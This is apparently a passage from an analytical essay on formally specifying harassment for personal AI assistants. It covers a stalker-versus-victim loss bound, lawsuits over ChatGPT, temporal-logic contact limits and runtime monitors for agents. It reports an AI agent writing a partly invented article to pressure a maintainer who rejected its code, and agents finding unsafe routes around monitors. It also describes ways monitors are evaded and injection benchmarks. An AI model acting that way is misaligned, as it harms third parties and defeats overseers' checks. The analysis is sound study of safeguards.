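The woman whose movements a man's assistant reports to him may never find out, and he may never act on the reports. If her utility covers only what she experiences, watching her then makes no difference to it. No alternative has a better outcome, so H2 fails and there is no harm whatever the default is. To get a different answer, the modeller must count being watched as bad for her in itself. If her life has a utility of 0.7 when someone is watching her and 1 when nobody is, H2 holds, and H1 again depends on the default. The assistant harms her if d = 1 but not if d = 0.7, because she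 is then no worse off than the reference level.

Most people would choose a default of 1 for a woman in her own home and a lower one for a woman crossing a supermarket with cameras in the ceiling, because of what they already think about privacy in homes and shops. The equations don't include those views, so the social norm has to come in through d.

Beckers and colleagues acknowledge this. In another of their examples, a diner leaves no tip. They would say that the diner harms an American waiter, who depends on tips, but not a European one, who expects none, even though the causal structure and the utilities are the same in both cases. They offer no general recipe for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as a strength, because it shows exactly where people disagree. That is a fair defence for a philosophical analysis, but a verifier cannot check for harm until someone has set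 the default to a number.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the default as the "expected or 'normal' utility" in a situation, which can mean either what usually happens or what a person is entitled to expect. Under the first meaning, a woman whom a man has watched for five years has a low default, so a sixth year does not count as harming her. Avoiding this result requires the second meaning, and someone then has to specify what she is entitled to expect.

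An alternative is to compare each action with a default action instead of a default utility. Richens, Beard and Thompson propose this in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), and object in an appendix that the definition by Beckers and colleagues counts some things as harm that people would not. But under their own definition, an agent that takes the default action never does harm. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor can follow the guidelines and still harm a patient who turns out to have a rare allergy. The designer of a personal AI would also have to decide whether the default is to answer the user's question or to leave the woman alone, which is most of what the specification was supposed to settle.

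Deciding whether harm occurred is also computationally intractable in general, although Beckers and colleagues expect practical models to have few variables. A model of how one message will affect a woman's life may need many.

### A claimed proof that harm cannot be specified

Some people conclude that formal specification is hopeless in principle. In *What is Harm?* (2025), Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, claims to have proved, using information theory, that no specification can completely capture harm when harm is defined outside the specification.

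Draw a case at random. Let O be the true verdict on it, harmful or harmless, and let V be the specification's verdict. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about O in bits, which is one bit if half of all cases are harmful. The mutual information I(O;V) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once V is known. It can never exceed H(O). Young's theorem is that it always falls short:

I(O;V) < H(O).

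The proof sketch is circular. It derives a contradiction from the claims that a perfect specification would leave nothing out and that the truth about harm, being external to the specification, contains information the specification lacks. But the second claim restates the inequality to be proved. If "external" means only that something outside the specification fixes the truth, the theorem is false. When someone tosses a coin in the next room and correctly calls out the result, the coin is external to the report, yet the report captures the full result.

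A later summary, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), rests the strict inequality partly on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. If a system sees data X and computes V from X alone, then I(O;V) ≤ I(O;X). A strict gap follows when X leaves some doubt about O. Suppose half of the people who send the sentence about the park are friends and half are under restraining orders. H(O) is then one bit, and the text supplies none of it. If the system also has a reliable register of orders, it gets the whole bit and the gap closes.

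It remains true, and important, that a specification can't recover context that never reached the system, but this doesn't show that the context must always be missing. The theorem also doesn't capture open texture, because it assumes that every case has exactly one correct verdict, which is doubtful in the case of the Christmas cards.

Young also proposes the ratio I(O;V)/H(O) as a safety measure and calls systems with a lower ratio more dangerous. But an assistant that refuses to send any message harasses nobody, and its ratio is zero because it returns the same verdict every time. To guarantee safety, a rule only has to block every harmful message, and it may block harmless ones too, as the conservative rules in the Guaranteed Safe AI paper do. So even if the inequality held everywhere, it would rule out a perfect definition of harm but still allow provable rules that block too much.

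Young's practical advice is better than the proof. It includes systems that detect their own uncertainty, human oversight, and hardware limits on what a machine can physically do. The hardware limits suit robots, because an engineer can cap their speed and force, but a letter has no speed or force to cap.

### Criticism or harassment: the Shambaugh case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The project requires a human who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run autonomous agents on their own computers. It was responding to an issue labelled as a good first task (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the submission.

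The agent then published an article about him, using his name. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reports that the agent looked through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information, and accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". The agent also presented invented details as facts. It published a second post about fighting gatekeepers and later an apology, but it left the original article up.

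The agent's article could reasonably be called criticism, since Shambaugh had made a public decision in a public role, and people whose work a maintainer rejects do sometimes write angry blog posts. But most of them don't research the maintainer's life, and he believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code. In a follow-up post, he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked its article directly, without his account or the original discussion. This is only his impression, but it fits the experiments, in which readers judged the same text differently depending on what else they had read.

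Some of the disagreement comes from missing facts. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a "social experiment". According to the statement Shambaugh reproduces, the operator neither ordered the article nor read it before publication, and had usually told the agent to answer comments without asking. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI.

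Even if the most likely version is true in every detail, the British test is hard to apply, because it depends on what a person knew or ought to have known. The agent that wrote the article isn't a person, and its operator hadn't read it. Whether someone harasses a stranger by leaving an agent unsupervised is a question like Waismann's about gold. On the conduct alone, "criticism" is probably still the better word, though it was unfair, partly false and possibly defamatory, because the agent wrote a few posts about one public decision and then stopped. Shambaugh calls it harassment, and if the agent had kept publishing, few people would disagree with him.

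The agent's configuration file contained a rule, written in plain English, that it should not be an asshole or leak private material, and that everything else was allowed. Whether the article broke that rule depends on the same disputed judgement.

A different rule could have required the operator to read and approve anything that named a person before it was published. This could have stopped the article without anyone deciding whether it was harassment. Software can find most names, and a log can record the approval. But the rule would not have stopped the article if the operator wanted it, which Shambaugh considers 20 per cent likely.

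## Why the same request can come from a stalker or from a victim

A man whose former girlfriend has moved away asks his assistant to find out where she lives now. A woman who moved to escape a stalker asks her assistant to find out where he lives now, because she thinks she saw his car outside the supermarket. The two requests can be identical except for the name. To tell them apart, the assistant needs to know what the user intends, and usually its only evidence is what the user says.

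### A lower bound on the cost of mistakes

An assistant cannot tell a stalker from an innocent user if their transcripts are identical, including the account details and any earlier conversation. Whether it helps, refuses or chooses at random, both have the same chance of getting help.

Let p be the share of harmful users among the people who produce this transcript, H the harm of helping one of them, and R the cost of refusing an innocent one. Refusing a stalker and helping an innocent user cost nothing. If the assistant helps with probability q, the expected loss per request is

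L(q) = q·pH + (1 − q)·(1 − p)R.

This is a weighted average of pH, the loss from always helping, and (1 − p)R, the loss from always refusing. An average can't be lower than the smaller of the two, so

L(q) ≥ min(pH, (1 − p)R).

A more intelligent assistant can't get below this bound, because the argument assumes nothing about how the assistant decides.

Take p = 0.02, H = 100 and R = 1. Out of 1,000 requests, 20 come from stalkers. Helping everyone costs 20 × 100 = 2,000, while refusing everyone costs 980, or 0.98 per request. The best available policy therefore turns away 980 people with good reasons in order to stop 20. Other values of p give different answers:

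| Share of harmful users (p) | Loss from always helping | Loss from always refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.999 | Help |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.995 | Help |
| 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Either |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.98 | Refuse |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | Refuse |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | Refuse |

The better policy changes at p = R/(H + R), which is 1 in 101 here, and the unavoidable loss is also highest there. An engineer who can't tell whether p is 0.5% or 2% therefore doesn't know which policy to choose. Measuring p is hard because stalkers don't identify themselves.

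If a stalker could find the address elsewhere in ten minutes, the assistant adds little harm by providing it, which lowers H. An innocent user could find it elsewhere too, which lowers R. If H and R fall by the same factor, the threshold does not change.

Before an attack at Florida State University that killed two people in April 2025, the gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT about certain guns, when the student union was crowded, and which shootings attract attention. Brown (2026), in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, defends the chatbot's answers by arguing that people ask such things for many harmless reasons. That is a good argument that any one asker is unlikely to be dangerous, but a mass shooting is so harmful that the expected harm may not be small. Her defence also depends on the answers having added little to the danger, which is plausible for the busy hours of a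 student union. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

### What a refusal costs a victim

Setting R at 1 for every innocent user is unrealistic. Suppose that 20 of the 980 are stalking victims, and that R is 50 for each of them because a victim who is refused can't tell whether she needs to move again. Refusing everyone then does 960 + 1,000 = 1,960 units of harm, against 2,000 for helping everyone. If R were 53 for each victim, helping everyone would do less harm.

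This assumes the assistant would give the victim a useful answer. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models answer people whose partners or former partners use technology to monitor, harass or control them. They collected 1,183 questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora, kept the 385 that fitted the topic, and sampled 193 of those to cover 17 types of abuse. They gave the questions to two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to two chatbots built for people facing partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. Experts judged whether the answers were accurate, complete, safe and possible to act on.

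The answers were ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete in 81 per cent of cases, and 60 per cent left out a critical safety warning. In eight answers about spyware on a phone, the GPT model recommended a VPN, which hides internet traffic from outsiders but doesn't remove spyware. Prakash and colleagues also surveyed 114 survivors. Some found the answers too long or too hard to follow, and some worried that the advice ignored the danger of provoking the abuser.

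These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better. But the prompt told the models to put the survivor's safety first, and an ordinary assistant doesn't get that hint about who is asking. A victim loses less from a refusal if the answers are poor, so as they improve, R rises and a policy of refusal becomes harder to defend.

The researchers also had to guess at intent. They flagged some questions as "potentially adversarial", including one that asked whether any spyware works properly on two recent iPhone models. A man who wants to spy on his wife would ask that, but so might a woman who suspects that her husband is already spying on her.

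### Why asking for a reason doesn't help much

If the assistant asks users why they want the address and helps everyone who says they are hiding from a stalker, stalkers will say so too. In the example, 40 people would then tell this story, and half of them would be lying. Helping all 40 would do 2,000 units of harm and refusing them would do 1,000, so the assistant should refuse them, including the 20 real victims, who have the strongest claim to its help. If it instead trusts everyone who gives a different reason, stalkers will switch to one of those reasons, such as organising a school reunion.

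Besides helping or refusing, the assistant could offer to forward a message to the person the user is looking for and let her decide whether to reply. If this reduces H to 10 and R to 0.3, the expected loss at p = 0.02 is 0.2 + 0.294 = 0.494, about half of the loss from refusing everyone. This works well for a real reunion, but a forwarded message from a stalker is still unwanted contact, and a victim who wants to know whether her stalker has moved nearby does not want to write to him.

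### Evidence that breaks the tie

To tell stalkers from victims more reliably, the assistant needs evidence that a stalker can't easily fake. The obvious candidates are verified identity, court orders and reports from the target, but each requires somebody to give up some privacy.

Checking a user's passport doesn't reveal what he wants, but it lets an AI company match him to its other records, so a man it has banned can't simply open a new account. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that sues AI companies, alleges in its complaints that before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI deactivated the shooter's account and she carried on with a second one. Verification also lets the company attach every user's questions to a legal name, and a woman in hiding has more reason than most people to avoid creating such a record.

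A court order can show that a user must stay away from the person he is asking about, or that the user is the person the order protects. Suppose a register of orders identifies 5 of the 20 stalkers. In the example with 20 victims, helping everyone else now does 1,500 units of harm, while refusing them does 1,960. The assistant should therefore switch to helping, which means giving addresses to the 15 stalkers whom no court has restrained. The register is also dangerous because it lists victims, and an order that bans a man from a woman's street has to name the street.

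The target usually has the best evidence that contact is unwelcome, but she can report a user only if she knows which company's assistant he is using. She then has to describe the abuse to a company she may have no relationship with. A stalker can also file a false report against the woman he is stalking, so that her assistant stops helping her. If the company checks reports, its staff may have to read the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

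A longer memory would help an assistant in some cases. Brown notes that the gunman's questions may have come up in separate sessions, and that he also talked to ChatGPT about homework, exercise and dating. An assistant that connected these conversations might notice a pattern that none of them shows alone. To look for one in his conversations, it would have to keep and analyse what every user says, including about depression and loneliness.

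### The assistant hears only one side

A friend who hears about a bad breakup may know both partners and have seen how they treat each other. A personal AI usually has only its user's account. It is also supposed to be on the user's side, which makes the problem worse.

A man who sincerely but wrongly believes that his former girlfriend abused him would pass any test of honesty, and his account may closely resemble that of a woman whose former boyfriend did abuse her. An assistant that treats the two accounts alike will either fail the woman by doubting her or encourage the man by believing him.

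According to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'*, a man alleges in a North Carolina lawsuit that ChatGPT reinforced his estranged wife's unfounded fears about him and helped her plan to poison him. Kiến Thức's *Người đàn ông kiện OpenAI vì ChatGPT bị cáo buộc tiếp tay*, a Vietnamese report, adds that prosecutors dropped the criminal charge against her in April 2026 for lack of evidence. He says he has read her chat logs. They may record what she feared and what ChatGPT replied, but they can't establish whether she had reason to be afraid.

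### Jane Doe v. OpenAI

In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco over a former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. The factual claims in the next three paragraphs are allegations from Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), which the firm filed for her under the name Jane Doe. She had not seen his chat logs when she sued, and relied instead on what he had sent her, his descriptions of his conversations with ChatGPT, and emails to OpenAI on which he had copied her.

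The man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, had come to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. After Doe ended the relationship, he asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, to analyse it. ChatGPT wrote dozens of reports in the style of a clinical assessment. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96 per cent and her 26 per cent. Another described her attempts to get him help as "weaponized concern". He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

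On 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account after an automated system flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons". The company rejected his appeal that day, but restored the account the next day and apologised. He then emailed OpenAI's safety team a link to a report that gave Doe's full name. On 13 November, Doe wrote to OpenAI, identified him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more.

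He left her threatening voicemails. On 31 December he had ChatGPT encode a message saying that she had disappeared and might not be alive, and he sent it to her and her family. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies, including bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, but on 8 April it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

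Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The complaint suggests that the employee who restored the account in August could have seen a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", but the screenshot showing that title dates from about 25 September. Another conversation title, "Fetal suffocation calculation", probably refers to the man's theory that a pregnant woman's sleep apnea deprives the fetus of oxygen. Volokh (2026) guesses this in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, and a list of the man's files in the complaint includes a paper on that theory.

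When the man first asked about the breakup, ChatGPT could hardly distinguish him from the many people who ask such questions in good faith. If the complaint is accurate, by mid-November OpenAI had his name, hers and an example of the reports, which was enough evidence to distinguish him, but didn't use it. An engineer could write a rule that after a target credibly reports a user, the assistant produces nothing about the target for that user. Someone would still have to judge whether the report is credible, but that takes one judgment per report instead of one per message.

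Edelson PC also suggests restoring an older OpenAI guideline that told the model to reject false premises. That might have helped when the man said that helicopters were watching him, but ChatGPT couldn't check whether Doe had mistreated him, and a model that rejected every such claim would also reject true ones. Edelson PC's suggestion that the model decline to characterise real, named individuals is more promising, at least for scored psychological reports on private people, because it doesn't require the assistant to tell stalkers from victims. The lower bound on loss is small whenever R is small, and few innocent users need such a report. A woman who wonders whether her partner is abusive can learn the warning signs without getting a score for him.

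On 13 April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation, but the complaint says Doe had made a report the previous November. On 27 May, Edelson PC still listed no outcome for the case.

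Doe had also asked the court to make OpenAI check that the man had not opened new accounts, according to the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026). Volokh objects that the man wasn't a party to the case, so the court restricted his access to a means of communication without hearing him. Volokh thinks such an order may still be justifiable, especially where another court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously unwell. That is reasonable, but a target may need protection before a court can make those findings.

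Futurism reports that Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old from Pennsylvania, was indicted in December 2025 on charges of stalking at least 11 women in several states while ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about women. An indictment does not establish guilt, but if one man does target 11 women, a rule that blocks only requests about the woman who reported him leaves the other ten unprotected. To protect them, the company would have to restrict the user himself, which makes a false report more damaging.

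### What developers' rules say about people who are not the user

OpenAI's usage policies, as Edelson PC quotes them, prohibit users from harassing others, profiling people's private information without their authorisation, or scoring individuals on their social behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published documents on how their models should behave, which both companies revise from time to time.

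Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should give weight to the instructions of its principals, the parties it works for, but should still care about other people's interests and weigh possible harm to them against the benefits of helping. For ambiguous requests, the constitution recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best for the group as a whole. Claude should therefore refuse some requests even if very few senders mean harm, and help with others even if most do. This is close to comparing pH with (1 − p)R, except that the model has to estimate p, H and R itself.

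The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec have something closer to a rule, which is that the assistant should not provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. The assistant may give out a public official's office number but not a personal one. Applied to home addresses, the rule protects the woman whose former boyfriend is looking for her, and nobody has to estimate how many users are stalkers. It also means refusing the woman who wants to know whether her stalker has moved nearby. The rule still requires judgment, because whether information counts as private or sensitive depends partly on context.

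## Repetition: rules over a history of contacts

A tenth letter can be harassment even if the first was not, because of what happened in between. An assistant's log holds much of that history, including how many letters went out, when, and whether the woman wrote back. Repetition is easier to express in logic than any other element of harassment, because it depends mostly on the order, timing and number of events.

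### Two rules about contact

Temporal logic adds words for time to ordinary logic. A runtime monitor has to decide before a message is sent, so it can use only words about the past. Two are enough here. "ONCE A" is true if A is true now or was at some earlier event. "A SINCE B" is true if B happened at some point and A has been true at every event after it.

Rule 1 is that the assistant sends no message to a person who has asked for contact to stop. At every event in the trace,

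for every person p: if Send(p), then not ONCE Stop(p).

The monitor has to store only one bit for each person, just as it had to store only one bit for the password rule. ONCE Stop(p) is true now if Stop(p) is true now or ONCE Stop(p) was true at the previous event. For a single named woman, the rule belongs to Boolean past-time logic, in which every basic statement is true or false at each event.

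As written, the rule lasts for ever. If people may change their minds, an engineer can replace the condition with

not ((not Invite(p)) SINCE Stop(p)),

which blocks messages only until she invites contact again.

Rule 2 limits the assistant to k unanswered messages to any one person in d days. Boolean past-time logic can count to a small fixed number by nesting, as in a message preceded by a message that was itself preceded by another. But it doesn't measure elapsed time, so it can't distinguish three messages in an hour from three in a decade. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so ONCE[0,30] A means A was true within the last 30 days. Nesting these operators still doesn't express the rule, because each inner window starts at the message the outer window found, so three nested windows of 30 days can reach back 90 days.

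The rule needs a count over one window. *Trace checking of Metric Temporal Logic with Aggregating Modalities using MapReduce* (2014) describes an operator for this, which limits how often an event has occurred in the previous K units of time. The monitor also has to count separately for each person. Metric first-order temporal logic with aggregation can do both, and a program called MonPoly checks event logs against formulas in it. As *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) explains, MonPoly treats each event as a small database, so a formula can refer to who received a message as well as to the fact that someone sent one. In MonPoly's style, with k = 3 and d = 30, a violation of rule 2 is

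(c ← CNT m; p ((NOT Reply(p)) SINCE[0,30] Send(p, m))) AND c > 3.

The SINCE part picks out every message m sent to p in the last 30 days that p has not replied to. CNT counts those messages for each p, and the formula is true when the count c is above 3. Without CNT, an engineer could name four messages and add six inequalities to say they are all different. A limit of 20 would take 21 names and 210 inequalities.

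### A trace of ten events

Suppose the man from the running example has found the woman's address and told his assistant to keep writing to her. A monitor enforces both rules, with k = 3 and d = 30. For each person it stores a stop bit and the dates of unanswered letters from the last 30 days.

| Day | Event | Decision | Unanswered letters stored (by day) | Stop bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assistant proposes a letter | Send | 0 | No |
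| 7 | Assistant proposes a letter | Send | 0, 7 | No |
| 9 | She writes: "How did you get this address?" | | None | No |
| 14 | Assistant proposes a letter | Send | 14 | No |
| 21 | Assistant proposes a letter | Send | 14, 21 | No |
| 28 | Assistant proposes a letter | Send | 14, 21, 28 | No |
| 35 | Assistant proposes a letter | Block (rule 2) | 14, 21, 28 | No |
| 45 | Assistant proposes a letter | Send | 21, 28, 45 | No |
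| 46 | She writes: "Do not contact me again" | | None | Yes |
| 52 | Assistant proposes a letter | Block (rule 1) | None | Yes |

The blocked letter on day 35 would have been the fourth in 30 days without a reply. By day 45, the letter from day 14 is 31 days old, so it no longer counts. The letter from day 35 doesn't count either, because it was never sent.

Her question on day 9 is hardly friendly, but it clears the list because it is a reply. Her refusal on day 46 also clears it. Under rule 2 alone, telling him to stop would have allowed him three more letters, so rule 2 is safe only in combination with rule 1.

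A short proof shows that the monitor enforces rule 2. Suppose four letters went out within 30 days and the woman didn't reply in between. When the assistant proposed the fourth, the other three were still on the list, because only a reply or the passing of 30 days removes a letter. But the monitor blocks every letter while the list has three entries, so the fourth can't have gone out. The proof assumes that every letter passes through the monitor, that the clock is right, and that the log links all her accounts to her.

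### A parent, a debt collector, a reporter and a stalker

A mother hears of an earthquake in the city where her adult daughter lives. She has her assistant send three messages in ten minutes, and the monitor blocks the fourth. Unless the daughter replies, the monitor will keep blocking messages for 30 days. An exception for emergencies would need a predicate to identify them, and a stalker can also claim to be worried about someone's safety.

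A debt collector who sends two letters a month never reaches the limit. Rule 1 affects him more, because any debtor can stop all his letters by asking, even one warning that he is about to sue. An engineer could exempt legal notices, much as British harassment law excuses conduct under legal authority, but the monitor would then need to recognise a legal notice.

Rule 1 also causes trouble for a reporter. A councillor told her never to contact him again, and a year later she receives documents suggesting that he took bribes. She wants to ask for his side before she publishes, but the monitor blocks her message. This protects a powerful man from an awkward question, but if the documents are forged, it also denies him the chance to say so.

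The stalker has his assistant order flowers for a woman on the first of every month. The monitor misses the flowers unless Send covers deliveries as well as messages. Even then, rule 2 never blocks a bouquet, because no 30-day period contains more than two, and rule 1 doesn't apply, because she is too frightened to answer. Over a year she receives twelve reminders that he knows where she lives. The court in *Lau* thought that even a yearly threat might amount to harassment.

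Changing the numbers doesn't solve this. Suppose the nephew who writes to his aunt every week gets no replies because her stroke has left her unable to write. For any window length, his busiest window contains at least as many contacts as the stalker's. Any choice of k and d that ever blocks the stalker will therefore block the nephew too, so a rule that only caps the number of unanswered contacts can't separate them.

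A determined user can also treat a cap as a target. An assistant told to write as often as the rules permit could send three letters every 31 days, or 36 in a year, without breaking a rule, even if the recipient never replied. The limit applies to each user separately, so ten men could each send that many to the same woman.

Rule 1 is still worth having for users who ignore a clear refusal, but rule 2 would probably work better if it slowed further messages instead of banning them. After three unanswered messages, the assistant could stop writing messages automatically and leave the user to type the next one. This would delay the worried mother by a minute and remove the automation that makes an assistant useful to a stalker.

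### Monitors for AI agents

Several research groups have recently built or tested monitors of this general kind for AI agents, mostly to protect data and money. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks an agent's tool calls (its requests to run functions such as "look up an order") against an engineer's rules about their sequence. One rule allows the agent to look up an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into first-order logic, and a solver checks whether the trace could still end in compliance if the proposed call were added. If it couldn't, the model has to generate something else. Kamath and colleagues prove that whenever Agent-C allows a call, a compliant trace stays compliant.

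They tested Agent-C on simulated customer service, with 115 ordinary tasks for a retailer and 50 for an airline. They also wrote 17 adversarial cases for each, in which the user asks for something the policy forbids, such as details of another customer's order. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful task in 29 per cent of the adversarial retail cases, and GPT-5 in 4 per cent. With Agent-C, both models followed the policy every time and did no harm. On ordinary retail tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent, so a strict monitor doesn't necessarily make an agent less useful.

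Some of these cases do protect a third party from the user, as a rule against harassment must. They work because the retailer's database records who owns each order. A rule against harassment depends on facts such as whether a woman wants a letter, which no database records.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name for enforcing policies on agents that can run any command on a computer. The system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, monitors what the command does to files and the network, and keeps the result only if the policy allows it. It also tracks where data came from. If an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it and tries to upload it again, Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, even though the two commands are identical.

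The test policy has 24 rules written in Lean 4, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of the policy for traces of any length, including that secret data never leaves the local network. In tests, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 per cent. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model as the monitor, caught 91.6 per cent of the same attacks in its default setting and wrongly blocked 9.7 per cent of the harmless runs.

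Much falls outside that scope. Sistla and colleagues report that 28 per cent of the runs in one benchmark and 22 per cent in the other can be judged only by reading their content, which no formal monitor can do. The Lean proofs also assume that Tether's account of each command is correct. The tracing in an early version had gaps, a weakness it shared with the laptop with the forgotten Bluetooth radio. It missed, for example, a way of giving one file two names. When the researchers set an AI agent to attack that version, 40 per cent of its attempts succeeded because of these gaps. Fixing the gaps brought the success rate down to zero.

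MonPoly, the program whose notation expresses rule 2, has also been tested on agents. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran it over recordings of earlier experiments. They wrote five rules of the form "no risky action without earlier approval", covering actions such as deletions, payments and outgoing messages. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of attempts to hijack an agent through instructions hidden in emails or web pages, the rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks on GPT-4o and 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. Each AgentDojo run contains only one message from the user, so nobody has a chance to approve anything, and the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have done as well.

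The checking was reliable. On another set of 483 attacks, four monitors flagged the same 347, and one of the four runs on an algorithm with a machine-checked proof. But on a third benchmark, R-Judge, the rules flagged only 23.6 per cent of unsafe records, against 16.3 per cent of safe ones. They missed most of the unsafe records because the harm was usually in the content, such as a privacy leak or bad advice, as it is in most harassment.

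Using contact history improved the results where the recordings contained it. When the rule on outgoing email flagged only recipients who had not appeared earlier in a contact field, false alarms on office tasks fell from 15.2 to 10.9 per cent, while detection fell only from 42.5 to 39.2 per cent. But this version would do little to protect a woman whose former boyfriend still has her in his address book, because the rule would not treat her as a new recipient.

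Kekatos and colleagues also tried a rule, almost identical in form to rule 2, that allows at most two operations of a device within six hours. MonPoly flagged the third operation in a burst and did not flag operations that were further apart. They invented the logs for this test because none of the three attack benchmarks records event times. So there is good evidence that engineers can write and check limits on contact, but hardly any evidence of how such limits perform with real agents.

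*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which can cap the number of calls to a tool, but its counters work only within a session. If a man opened a new session with his personal AI every week, the count would start from zero each time unless an engineer carried it over.

People can also forge a history of contacts. Kekatos and colleagues planted a single line that made an attacker look like an established contact, and between 94 and 99 per cent of the runs that the monitor had flagged then passed. They fixed this by trusting a contact only if the agent's own lookup had returned it. A stalker has even more control over his own mailbox. He could open an account in the woman's name and send himself a friendly answer, which would clear the list under rule 2. A monitor could accept replies only from the address the assistant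 had written to, but this helps only if the man can't change that address.

### What "0% harm" means

Kamath and colleagues count a run as harmful if the agent breaks the written policy and completes the harmful task. They define the task by listing the malicious calls for each case by hand. A run that follows the policy can't count as harmful, whatever its effects. Since Agent-C makes every run follow the policy, its harm score is 0 per cent by definition. The adversarial cases are a useful check that the software works as designed, but they can't show that the policy covers every harm.

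This measure is sensible for a retailer because the policy covers most of what the retailer cares about, such as requiring refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Rules 1 and 2 cover much less of what matters to someone being stalked. An assistant that sent the victim flowers on the first of every month would score 100 per cent for conformance and 0 per cent for harm.

A blocked agent may also look for another way to finish its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, including one in which a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Agent-C's results point the other way. Still, if the monitor blocks letters to the woman, the assistant might write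 to her sister and ask her to pass on a message. Send(p) would be false because p is the woman, not her sister.

### Reading a request to stop

The formulas are only as good as their *atoms*, the basic predicates that the logic doesn't break down. A mail program can log Send and Reply, but Stop has to be interpreted, because people ask for contact to stop in ordinary language. Agent-C lets developers supply functions that look up facts, such as one that compares a refund's payment method with the one on record. An engineer could add a function called has_asked_to_stop and write rule 1 in a single line, but that function would have to determine from the woman's letters whether she had asked for contact to stop.

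"Do not contact me again" is clearly a request to end contact. "I need some space this month" may also be a request to end contact permanently, phrased kindly because the woman writing it is afraid of the man she is writing to. "Please don't write to me at work" might mean that he should write to her home, or it might be the most she dares to say. "Stop it, you're making me blush" is an invitation to continue.

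The text predicates in ContrAgent only match patterns. A pattern for the word "stop" would match "don't stop writing" and miss "I think it's best if we leave it here". Kekatos and colleagues had this problem even with the names of tools. One of their keywords for approval, "ack", also matched the names of tools for the chat service Slack, and the monitor treated some read-only tools as approvals or payments. Correcting both errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent.

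Better translation from English into logic won't remove this difficulty. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 25 to 34 per cent of descriptions into a formal planning language. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the retailer's written policy into rules for Agent-C that scored the same as the hand-written ones. But even a perfect translation of "don't write to people who have asked you to stop" contains the predicate Stop, and something still has to decide when it is true.

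An engineer can avoid the problem by making Stop an event that a machine can log. Every message from an assistant could carry a link that ends contact, and clicking it would set the stop bit. Rule 1 would then be about as easy to prove as the laptop's password rule. But the target has to do the work of opening the message and clicking the link. The man also learns that she has read the message when his assistant next refuses to write. Alternatively, a trained classifier could decide which replies count as requests to stop. Sistla and colleagues suggest classifiers for the attacks that Tether can't detect, with guarantees that hold "modulo the classifier's correctness".

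Whether contact is unwanted can be even harder to establish, because there may be no reply to classify. The log looks the same for the aunt who can't write back and the woman who is afraid to. The assistant could ask each of them whether she minds the messages, but the second woman would then get another message from the man she is afraid to answer.

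## Privacy norms written as logic

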